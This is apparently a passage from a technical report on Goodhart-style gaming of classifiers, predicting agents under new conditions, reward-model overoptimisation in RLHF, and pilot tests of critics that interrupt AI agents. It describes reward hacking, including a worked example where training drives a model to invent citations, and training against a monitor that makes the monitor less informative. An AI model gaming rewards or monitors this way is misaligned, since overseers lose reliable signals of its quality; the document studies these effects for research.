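The proof starts with two variables, A and B, that are directly causally linked in an unknown direction. B is the outcome, A takes no effort to change, and every other change takes too much effort to be worthwhile. If A causes B, some change to A raises B on average, so the procedure must return a classifier that rewards that change. If B causes A, changing A can't affect B, so the procedure must report failure. The result therefore shows which variable causes the other, and repeating the test for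 every linked pair shows the direction of every link. Observational data alone generally can't show this, so the procedure must also rely on causal knowledge from another source.

The theorem assumes that the variables are bounded, that no hidden factor affects several of them, and that whenever one variable causes another, some change to the cause raises the average of the effect. Under these assumptions, a developer who can reliably choose classifiers that reward improvement must have causal knowledge, perhaps from experiments or from an understanding of how the system works. A developer without that knowledge could still happen to choose a classifier that rewards improvement, so the theorem doesn't show that designing good incentives is impossible or that a particular classifier will fail.

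Gaming in this sense isn't always bad. If a classifier mistakenly blocks a security researcher's harmless request, the researcher may reword it. This counts as gaming because it changes the classifier's output without changing the risk, but it also corrects an error. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that people usually judge such behaviour from the point of view of whoever runs the system.

### Allowing for manipulation in advance

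Designers can include people's likely responses in the predictor. Suppose a score gives weight w to a feature, each extra point of score is worth one unit to a person, and raising the feature by m takes effort equivalent to cm²/2 units. The person's best choice is m = w/c, which raises the score by w²/c. If c is the same for everyone, all scores rise equally and the designer can subtract the increase.

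The distortion is worse when manipulation is harder for some people than for others. With a weight of 2, people whose c is 1 raise their scores by 4 points, while those whose c is 4 raise theirs by 1. This 3-point gap reflects skill at manipulation. Halving the weight shrinks the gap to 0.75 points, but it also halves the credit for real differences in the feature.

Hennessy and Goodhart analyse this kind of model in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*. With quadratic costs like these, the inflation of the score is proportional to the sum of squared weights, which ridge regression also penalises to avoid overfitting. They propose judging each candidate set of weights on the features as they would be after people responded to those weights, which requires knowing the costs.

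In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, a large field experiment in Kenya, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight estimated how hard it was for people to manipulate different aspects of their phone use. They used a smartphone app and paid people to change particular behaviors. Decision rules that allowed for this difficulty outperformed rules from standard machine learning. The experiment fits the theorem by Miller and colleagues, because the better rules drew on evidence about what people do when their incentives change. However, the estimates apply to particular people and tools. If a new program can rewrite a blocked request in a second, an older estimate of how hard it is to reword one is no longer useful.

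### Who adapts in an AI system

The economic argument is about people who notice a rule and can gain by responding to it. AI systems involve such people, but also models whose behaviour changes only through training or in response to the text they are given.

| Who or what adapts | What can change | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Wording, timing, accounts, choice of product | Within minutes for one user, longer for a trick to spread |
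| Developers who build on a model | Prompts, tools, error handling | Usually with their next update |
| The trained model | Weights | When someone trains it with the rule in place |
| The trained model during a run | Its next actions | Immediately, if warnings or refusals appear in its input |

The analogy with economics fits best for users trying to get around a block. Automated attackers, like the one in Anthropic's internal test, may adapt faster than people. Ordinary users may also change the pattern without trying to. For example, if users who keep getting mistaken refusals leave, the remaining requests may be more dangerous on average.

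For an agent with fixed weights, the analogy can be weak. If a developer lowers a threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 and nothing in the agent's input mentions it, the agent will act as before until the first interruption. Its baseline risk on the same tasks stays the same, and the main uncertainty is the effect of the interruption itself. Vasudev and colleagues measured a large drop in success after letting their critic intervene, but that drop could occur without the agent adapting to the critic.

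If a developer penalises every run that the critic flags, training will favour whatever lowers the critic's score, which may be better work or just fewer visible signs of trouble. The people in Lucas's examples can respond to a rule as soon as someone announces it, but training changes a model only after its runs have been scored. A developer can therefore test the model between updates, although training against a reward model may involve many updates in a short time.

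### Predicting an agent in a new setting

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how far an agent's past behaviour can, in principle, be used to predict what it will do under new conditions. They assume that the agent acts as if it had an internal model of causes and effects and always chose the action with the best expected result. They also assume that this model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the original setting, and that observers have seen those effects.

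The main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. In the original setting, 60% of patients recover with A and 40% with B, so the AI prefers A. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives them all healthy blood pressure.

Bellot and colleagues describe two internal models that fit the original data exactly. In one, 80% of the new patients would recover with A and 20% with B. In the other, 40% would recover with A and 80% with B. An AI with the first model would keep choosing A, while an AI with the second would switch to B. The hospital cannot tell from any record of the original setting which one it has.

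The reason is the same as for the wide bounds on rerouted requests. Among the 40% of patients who already had healthy blood pressure, all recover with A and half recover with B, but we don't know how the other 60% would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure. Overall recovery could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100% with A, and from 20% to 80% with B. The advantage of A lies between −40 and +80 percentage points, so either drug could be better.

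If 90% of patients had started with healthy blood pressure, and those patients had recovered at the same rates, the range would be 90% to 100% for A and 45% to 55% for B. An observer could then be sure that the AI would choose A. So the original data can support a firm prediction when the new condition was already common.

Prediction is harder when the AI learns that something has changed but not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that its past behaviour then does not rule out any action. Partial information about the new setting generally helps, but it may not be enough. In one example, the share of patients with high blood pressure was known to rise from 40% to 90%, and their bounds still did not rule out either treatment. Observing the AI in several settings narrows the bounds, as do justified assumptions about which causes are absent.

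Weaker assumptions about the agent widen the range again. When the internal model's probabilities were allowed to differ from the true ones by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of distance, the lower limit on A's advantage fell from −40 to −55 points. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that pursues a quantity correlated with recovery rather than recovery itself. If nobody knows how closely the two are related, the AI's past behaviour again cannot be used to predict its choices in a new setting.

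These are worst-case limits, and an agent may in practice behave much as it did before. But a developer who has tested an agent only without monitoring can't rely on the theory for assurance about how the agent will act when a monitor can stop it. The developer needs tests with the monitor in place or knowledge of how the agent chooses its actions.

### How much modelling is enough

None of this requires a developer to model every user's motives. Heckman and Urzua, in *Comparing IV with Structural Models*, discuss Marschak's maxim, which is to choose methods that can answer a well-posed question with minimal assumptions. A company deciding between thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7 can randomly assign accounts to each and compare the harm, without knowing why one works better. The comparison needs to last long enough for users to respond, and a rule that covers 1% of accounts may give attackers too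 little reason to adapt.

Small changes may also leave a pattern intact. Nobody has robbed Fort Knox, the US gold depository, so its records show no link between guards and robberies. Removing one guard would probably change nothing, but removing all of them would give thieves a new reason to try. Similarly, slightly changing an existing threshold is less likely to disrupt behaviour than introducing blocking for the first time.

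Lucas warned against assuming that people will adapt slowly, since a tax that people know is temporary can change spending at once. A small rule change can also change behaviour a great deal. If a system reviews every payment of $1,000 or more, fraudsters may send $999, and raising the limit to $1,100 lets them send $1,099. The pattern may hold for most payments but fail for the fraudulent ones the rule is meant to catch.

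A model of people's responses can also be wrong. Grossman reports in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that other economists showed the method Lucas and Thomas Sargent proposed for evaluating policy is open to Lucas's own criticism. Grossman's remedy is to model the policymaker's choices as well. If a developer tightens a classifier after each public scandal, the model would include the tightening as part of the system rather than as an outside event. Economists also disputed how much shifts in people's responses mattered in practice. Keynesians who looked for these shifts generally concluded that the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s had other causes.

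Manski's answer is to judge a decision by how it performs in every situation that might be true, including those the model leaves out. Suppose a company can block flagged requests automatically or send them to human reviewers, and measures the benefit of each in harmful outcomes prevented, minus an allowance for the trouble it causes:

| Decision | Benefit if users don't adapt | Benefit if users adapt | Largest possible regret |
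|---|---|---|---|
| Block automatically | 30 | −10 | 20 |
| Send to reviewers | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Under a model fitted to past data, with no allowance for adaptation, blocking is the better option. Sending requests to reviewers has the smaller maximum regret, meaning the benefit lost by not choosing the better option, so a cautious company that doesn't know how users will respond might prefer it. If the company assigns a probability to adaptation, blocking has the higher expected benefit only when that probability is below one third.

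## Training a model against a reward model

In RLHF, developers train a model to write answers that a reward model scores highly. These answers may be unlike the ones on which the developers measured the reward model's accuracy.

### One round of RLHF

Developers begin by fitting the reward model r to pairs of chosen and rejected answers. They minimise the average Bradley-Terry loss, which Malik and colleagues write, for a prompt x, as

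$$\log\left(1+e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}})\,-\,r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so fitting mostly corrects pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order. Developers then measure its accuracy on other pairs, often from a public benchmark. The answers in RewardBench 2, for example, come from 20 models and some human writers.

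Next, the model in training writes answers to a set of prompts, and the reward model scores them. From the first batch, these answers differ from those in the accuracy test, which came from other sources. The difference can grow as training changes the model. Researchers call answers from the model in training "on-policy" and all others "off-policy".

An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the model writes a new batch. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give the usual objective as

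$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model writes answer y, and π₀ is the same for the starting model. The second term is the KL penalty, a charge for drifting away from the starting model. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

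$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

which is zero if the model has not changed and grows as the model comes to favour answers that it rarely wrote before. The constant λ sets the size of the charge.

Suppose a starting model invents a citation in 1% of its answers to some prompt, and that these are its worst answers. The reward model gives them about 3 points and all other answers about 0. It ranks two answers correctly if both or neither contain an invented citation, and wrongly if only one does. Only 2% of pairs of the starting model's answers mix the two kinds, so the reward model is 98% accurate. The model that maximises the objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

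| | Answers with an invented citation | Reward model's accuracy on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 98% |
| After training, λ = 1 | 17% | 72% |
| After training, λ = 0.5 | 80% | 68% |
| After training, λ = 0.25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The reward model is the same in every row. Its accuracy falls as the two kinds of answer mix and recovers once nearly every answer contains an invented citation. A developer who measured accuracy only on the final model's answers would find almost no errors.

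### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as a system optimises harder against a reward model. Collecting enough human grades would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model, mostly without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller reward model's score kept rising. Researchers call optimising past the peak overoptimisation.

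With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain R in the gold score followed one curve for best-of-N sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, best-of-N gains most at d = 2.5 and loses the whole gain by d = 5. The KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so the peak comes at about 1,400 answers per prompt, but losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning isn't slowed in this way, because each update starts from the model the previous one produced. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly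 predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Random error in the scores can't by itself explain the fall. Suppose a score equals true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Then half of any gain in the score is a gain in true quality, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never drops. The gold score did drop, so the errors must have had some other structure, such as being larger among the answers that optimisation favours.

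In these experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, models trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold score. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall when the reward comes from a rubric, a written list of criteria. On a set of hard medical questions that differed from the training data, the trusted score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600 it had fallen, while the proxy score had risen to 72%.

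Gao and colleagues had no tidy formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the most drift that the developer allows. A larger budget stops helping once the data are the limit, so the budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Data also have steeply diminishing returns: if the gain followed √log M exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, this curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gains, although for the smallest reward models a curve in log M fitted about as well. The tests covered best-of-N sampling and an idealised reweighting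 of sampled answers, but no actual training.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. The reward models were language models that compared two stories. Gao and colleagues had found that a larger trained model peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as a smaller one. But with one kind of reward model in the newer experiments, the 8-billion-parameter model peaked around training step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when training ended around step 460. The results don't strictly conflict, since the earlier peaks are measured in KL divergence and the newer ones in training steps. Still, a training schedule that is safe for a small model may be too long for a larger one.

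Too heavy a penalty can prevent real improvement as well as overoptimisation. Raychev and colleagues tried five penalties, and the trained model's rating peaked at about 1,120 with the lightest and at less than 400 with the heaviest.

### Accuracy and the quality of the trained model

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more accurate reward models reliably produce better models, which would let developers simply pick the most accurate one. The researchers made ten reward models by randomly flipping different shares of the labels in the training data, then used each in turn as the gold standard for the other nine. They scored each trained model by dividing its gain by the gain from optimising directly for the gold standard.

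The rank correlation between accuracy and this score was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy can therefore help rule out poor reward models, but reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different results.

Measuring accuracy on answers from the model about to be trained raised the correlation only slightly for PPO, to 0.65, and lowered it for best-of-N, to 0.64. The quality of the answers in the test mattered more. Accuracy was most informative for PPO when the test compared very good answers with middling ones, and for best-of-N when it compared middling answers with poor ones. The PPO result makes sense if PPO moves the model towards the best answers, where a reward model's mistakes do the most damage.

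Accuracy still does not reliably predict how well newer reward models work in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* used 13 of them to train four language models. The correlation between accuracy and true improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even after the paper adjusted for errors that do little harm. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that larger reward models generally produced better models. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model mainly made answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths stable. But reward models with higher benchmark scores did not necessarily produce better models.

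The clearest contrast comes from Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, who used two judges with nearly equal accuracy to train the same model, Qwen3-8B:

| | Qwen3-14B as judge | RRM-32B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 (in pairs) | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct HelpSteer3 verdicts with unsound reasons | 40.0% | 59.0% |
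| Effect on the trained model | Improved | Got worse |

Reward rose steadily in both runs, so neither the benchmarks nor the training curve revealed the problem, but the judges' written reasons did. In one of the paper's examples, a user is upset about a failed presentation. The judge correctly picks the kinder reply, but its written reason is that the reply has bullet points. A model trained on such verdicts can learn to write bullet points, much as confounded preference data can train a reward model to favor jargon.

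Across the judges that Lai and colleagues tested, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained model's average performance. A stricter score, which counted a verdict only if its reasons were sound, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. This result is promising, but it is based on few judges, including the paper's own. Gemini 3 Pro also both wrote most of the reference reasons and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them.

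Training a judge to be more accurate may make its reasons worse. Rewarding Qwen3-14B only for correct verdicts raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 to 75.5%, but also raised the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding it for sound reasons as well raised accuracy to 76.3% and lowered that share to 29.2%. A model trained with this judge also performed better, averaging 61.7 on eight benchmarks, against 59.4 for the model trained with the judge rewarded only for correct verdicts.

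Judges that write out their reasoning don't always train better models. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reasoned before each verdict with judges that gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the verdict-only judges trained the higher-rated model in seven of eight matched settings. A judge could also become more accurate but less useful for training another model. One reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% at step 250 of its own training to 82.3% at step 300, but the earlier version trained the better story-writing model.

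These ratings came from a 32-billion-parameter evaluator that was also a verdict-only judge, so it may have favoured stories from models trained by that kind of judge. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the one from the verdict-only judge's model in just 42. High ratings could also hide a loss of variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a model trained by a verdict-only judge opened with the same line. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning may not explain the difference in ratings.

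Most studies of this question share the weakness of using another learned model to define true quality. None of these comparisons trained a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so the exact correlations may not hold for frontier systems. Still, it would be odd to assume without testing that accuracy becomes a reliable guide there.

### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues offer one explanation for why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but learning also depends on how far apart they are. They measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the trained model's own answers to a prompt:

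$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose a model is equally likely to write any of four answers. One reward model scores them −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and another scores them −0.06, −0.02, 0.02 and 0.06. If this ranking of the answers is right, both reward models are 100% accurate, but the variance of the scores is 0.2 for the first and 0.002 for the second.

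In a simple model with a separate adjustable weight for each answer and no KL penalty, the push that training gives to the weight of answer y is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)$$

where r̄ is the average score of the model's current answers. If all the likely answers score about the same, every push is close to zero and the model barely changes.

Razin and colleagues prove a more general result for language models. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start of training. This holds for both the true reward and the reward model's score. In the example of four answers, the second reward model's variance is one hundredth of the first's, so its minimum time is about 4.6 times as long. The researchers prove the bound by showing that when variance is low, the objective is nearly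 flat and can't steepen quickly during training.

Multiplying all the scores by 10 would restore the variance, but it would also amplify the noise in each update, which developers estimate from a sample of answers. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling the scores did not change their results.

They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower at raising true reward than one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. The inaccurate reward model only has to score one good answer far above all the others. The theorem covers a simple case in which the model being trained has a separate weight for each answer, and it shows what is possible, not what usually happens.

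To test the idea, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used the scores from ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the true reward. They then built five reward models from training sets in which 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts came with pairs of Pythia's own answers, and the rest came with answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores compressed into a narrower range, which lowered their variance but kept the model's perfect accuracy. The researchers put all the scores on a common scale before comparing them.

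| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward model raised true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one of the ordinary reward models did better than ArmoRM, although ArmoRM's score was what the researchers were trying to raise.

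After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The correlation was −0.28 for on-policy accuracy and −0.51 for off-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

The squeezed reward model strongly influences the correlations because there are so few reward models and it combines perfect accuracy with slow learning by design. The negative figures therefore don't mean that accuracy is harmful, and Razin and colleagues note that accuracy and improvement are not always negatively related. Without the squeezed model, the experiment could not show whether variance or on-policy accuracy speeds up learning, because the two have a correlation of 0.999 among the five ordinary reward models. The low usefulness of off-policy accuracy is easier to see in the table, where the reward model that is the most accurate of the five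 on UltraFeedback's answers is the worst at ranking Pythia's.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* uses a similar analysis to show how a wrong score can speed up learning. Suppose a model writes the best answer to a prompt 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and a bad one the rest of the time, and the true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the push is 0.014 on the best answer and 0.37 on the mediocre one. Training may then settle on the mediocre answer for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores that answer −1, the push on it becomes slightly negative and the best answer becomes more likely instead.

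The same thing can happen with partial credit. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier for the model at first, giving half credit for each could teach the model only the easier one, while rewarding only responses that followed both could teach it both. In some other cases, half credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

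### When accuracy is enough

Accuracy still limits reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving or while getting worse. Razin and colleagues found that with an imperfect reward model, true reward levelled off sooner in long training and could fall. More accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward with less drift from the starting model. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance increased its own score the most for every language model, but true reward did not rise to match because that reward model was inaccurate. The best of the four differed between language models, so no single ranking could have been right for all of them.

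For best-of-N selection, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because it ranks the best available answer first and the size of the gap in scores doesn't affect the choice. The squeezed reward model that made Pythia's training so slow would therefore be an ideal selector. Malik and colleagues found that accuracy is also a good predictor of how well imperfect reward models select answers. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each prompt, and benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

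*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that in best-of-N sampling, a larger N gives an imperfect reward model more chances to pick an answer that exploits its errors. Good results in selection also don't guarantee good results in training. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three standard reward models did about equally well in best-of-N, but two of them quickly made the model worse when used for PPO training.

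The same accuracy figure can therefore justify one use of a reward model and not another. To choose among a few answers, a developer mainly needs to know that the reward model ranks that kind of answer well. A short training run also requires enough spread between the scores of answers the trained model is likely to write. In a long training run, much depends on how the reward model scores answers that the trained model doesn't write yet, and nobody can measure that in advance using existing answers. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) found that training against a monitor's verdicts can also make the monitor's scores less informative about the trained model's outputs.

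Malik and colleagues trained models with PPO against 17 reward models and found that benchmark accuracy helped identify the weakest reward models. But reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from about 50 to 68 gave similarly good results, as long as they suited the model being trained. Results dropped sharply if the reward model came from a different line of models or if its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. In those cases, some of the most accurate reward models helped little. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a top-scoring reward model's recipe to train a reward model from their own model, instead of using the published one.

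## Testing an intervention in a pilot

A developer can measure the effect of interrupting an agent by running the same tasks with and without interruptions. Vasudev and colleagues did this with their critic, the small language model that predicted failed runs with an AUC of 0.94. When they let it intervene on a question-answering benchmark, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to 38%, while another's stayed at 70.3%.

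### One critic and three agents

The critic had 0.6 billion parameters. When its estimate of the risk of failure exceeded 0.6, the system undid the agent's last step or added a warning. The agents ran on the language models Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1.

The tasks came from three benchmarks. HotPotQA has questions whose answers combine facts from more than one article, GAIA sets research tasks for a general assistant, and ALFWorld describes a household in text and asks the agent to do chores in it. The researchers used 100 tasks from HotPotQA, 30 from GAIA and 202 from ALFWorld, and ran each one three times. These are the success rates when the system acted on the critic's raw scores:

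| Benchmark | Agent | No intervention | Undo the step | Add a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| HotPotQA | GLM | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM | 34.4% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax | 46.7% | 13.3% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 5.8% | 7.9% | 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM | 14.7% | 15.8% | – |

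Correcting the critic's calibration did not rescue MiniMax, which still lost 26 points on HotPotQA when the system undid its steps.

With raw scores, the system interrupted GLM 2.5 times per task and MiniMax 2.8 times, so the number of interruptions doesn't explain why the agents differed so much. MiniMax often failed to answer after an interruption, and the share of HotPotQA questions it left unanswered rose from 3% to 46%.

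Vasudev and colleagues trace the losses to interruptions in an agent's first two steps, in runs where the agent would have answered correctly straight away without them. In one example, the question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*. The agent, Qwen, immediately had the answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic flagged that step. The agent then started a search, which the critic also flagged, and used up its 18 steps without answering.

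### Recoveries and disruptions

Let p be the failure rate without the intervention. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that become successes when the intervention is on, and the disruption rate d is the share of the original successes that become failures. Out of all tasks, p·r change for the better and (1 − p)·d change for the worse, so

$$\text{change in success rate} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

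The change is zero when the two terms are equal, which happens at a failure rate of

$$p^* = \frac{d}{r+d}$$

The intervention helps above this break-even rate and does harm below it. AUC is not in the formula, although a better critic could lower d by leaving more good runs alone.

The recovery rate r and the disruption rate d have different denominators, so raw counts can't replace them in the break-even formula. In one pass through the 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen succeeded on 58 without the critic. The intervention recovered 7 of the 42 failures and disrupted 11 of the 58 successes, a net loss of 4 percentage points. So r was 17% and d was 19%, which gives a break-even failure rate of 53%. Using the counts 7 and 11 instead would give 61%.

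Vasudev and colleagues propose estimating p, r and d in a pilot of about 50 tasks, and deploying the intervention only if p exceeds the break-even rate by a safety margin. In their ALFWorld pilot, p was 89%, r was 12% and d was 56%, so the break-even rate was 0.56/0.68, or 82%. The expected change in the success rate was 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, a gain of 4.5 percentage points. The intervention ruined more than half of the runs that would have succeeded without it, but those made up only 11% of all runs.

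With the same r and d, an agent that failed less often would lose from the intervention:

| Failure rate without intervention | Recovered | Disrupted | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 10.7% | 6.2% | +4.5 points |
| 82% | 9.8% | 10.1% | about 0 |
| 60% | 7.2% | 22.4% | −15.2 points |
| 40% | 4.8% | 33.6% | −28.8 points |

A high failure rate doesn't justify intervention by itself, because some failures can't be recovered. Vasudev and colleagues also had Qwen write software fixes in a single attempt, without tools or a chance to debug. It failed 90% of the time, yet adding a warning changed nothing. Undoing the attempt lowered success from 10.0% to 7.8%, a difference well within the noise. As r approaches zero, the break-even failure rate approaches 100%.

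### What a better critic could have added

A badly chosen threshold doesn't seem to explain the poor result. On HotPotQA, the researchers tried six thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 for Qwen, and every one left it below its 57% baseline. Scores ranged from 43% at 0.5 to 54% at 0.7. The thresholds on either side of 0.5 both gave 51%, so some of the variation is probably chance.

Replacing the critic with random interruptions at the same rate gave 49%, compared with 51% for the critic at its usual threshold. The critic's ability to tell bad runs from good ones therefore added about 2 points. A crude rule that allowed interruptions only after the fifth step reached 53%. If all the harm came from the first two steps, that rule should have removed it, but a gap of 4 points is too small to confirm this or rule it out. On ALFWorld, where interruptions had helped Qwen, late interruptions brought no gain.

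A critic with 14 billion parameters did not forecast better than the small one. The researchers trained it in four ways, and its best AUC was 0.927, against 0.936 for the small critic. They never let it intervene, so the experiment did not test whether a larger critic would make interventions more effective.

The strongest evidence comes from assuming a perfect critic, one that interrupts only the runs that would otherwise fail. Disruptions then vanish and the gain is p·r. The researchers compared this ceiling on HotPotQA with a perfect choice between two finished runs:

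| Agent | No intervention | Perfect failure prediction | Perfect choice between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

Choosing between finished runs gains 7 to 11 points here (the paper's text says 11 to 17), compared with 4 to 8 for perfect prediction. It also can't disrupt a run, so Vasudev and colleagues recommend it when d is larger than r. But it needs a second full run, and a real selector makes mistakes. When they let the critic choose between a success and a failure, it was right in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. These samples are too small to show much.

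Forecasts made partway through a run are unlikely to be perfect. *Last Step Matters* (2026) concludes that an agent's uncertainty partway through a long task may be of limited use for deciding when to step in. A developer can instead limit false alarms. In *Learn then Bet* (2026), a monitor designed to do this saved 34% of a coding agent's tokens and raised the precision of its output from 18.3% to 21.6%, at a false-positive rate of 13.6%. The token savings are useful, but precision can rise just because the agent delivers fewer wrong answers, even if it solves no more tasks.

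### What fifty tasks can show

The ALFWorld pilot correctly indicated that the intervention would raise success rates. In the full test, the increase was between 0.3 and 2.8 points, depending on the agent and the version. But a pilot of that size could easily have shown a decrease instead.

With a success rate of 11%, one pass through 50 tasks produces only five or six successes from which to estimate d. If the intervention disrupts two out of five, d is 40% and the break-even rate is 77%. If it disrupts all five, the break-even rate rises to 89%, about the same as the failure rate, and intervening no longer helps. The recovery rate is also uncertain, since 12% of about 45 failures is only five recoveries. Running the same 50 tasks three times would give about 16 successes, though repeated runs of one task provide less information than runs of different tasks.

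It is simpler to work with the net change. Let b be the share of all tasks that the intervention recovers, c the share that it disrupts, and δ = b − c. With n different tasks, each run once with and once without the intervention, the standard error of the net change is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-\delta^2}{n}}$$

For the ALFWorld pilot this is 5.8 points, so the 95% interval around the gain of 4.5 runs from roughly −7 to +16.

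Rearranging the formula gives the number of tasks needed to detect a change of δ. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test at the 5% level,

$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{b+c-\delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

| Case | Recovered | Disrupted | Net change | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax on HotPotQA | 4% | 30% | −26 points | about 30 |
| ALFWorld pilot | 10.7% | 6.2% | +4.5 points | about 640 |
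| Qwen on HotPotQA, one pass | 7% | 11% | −4 points | about 870 |

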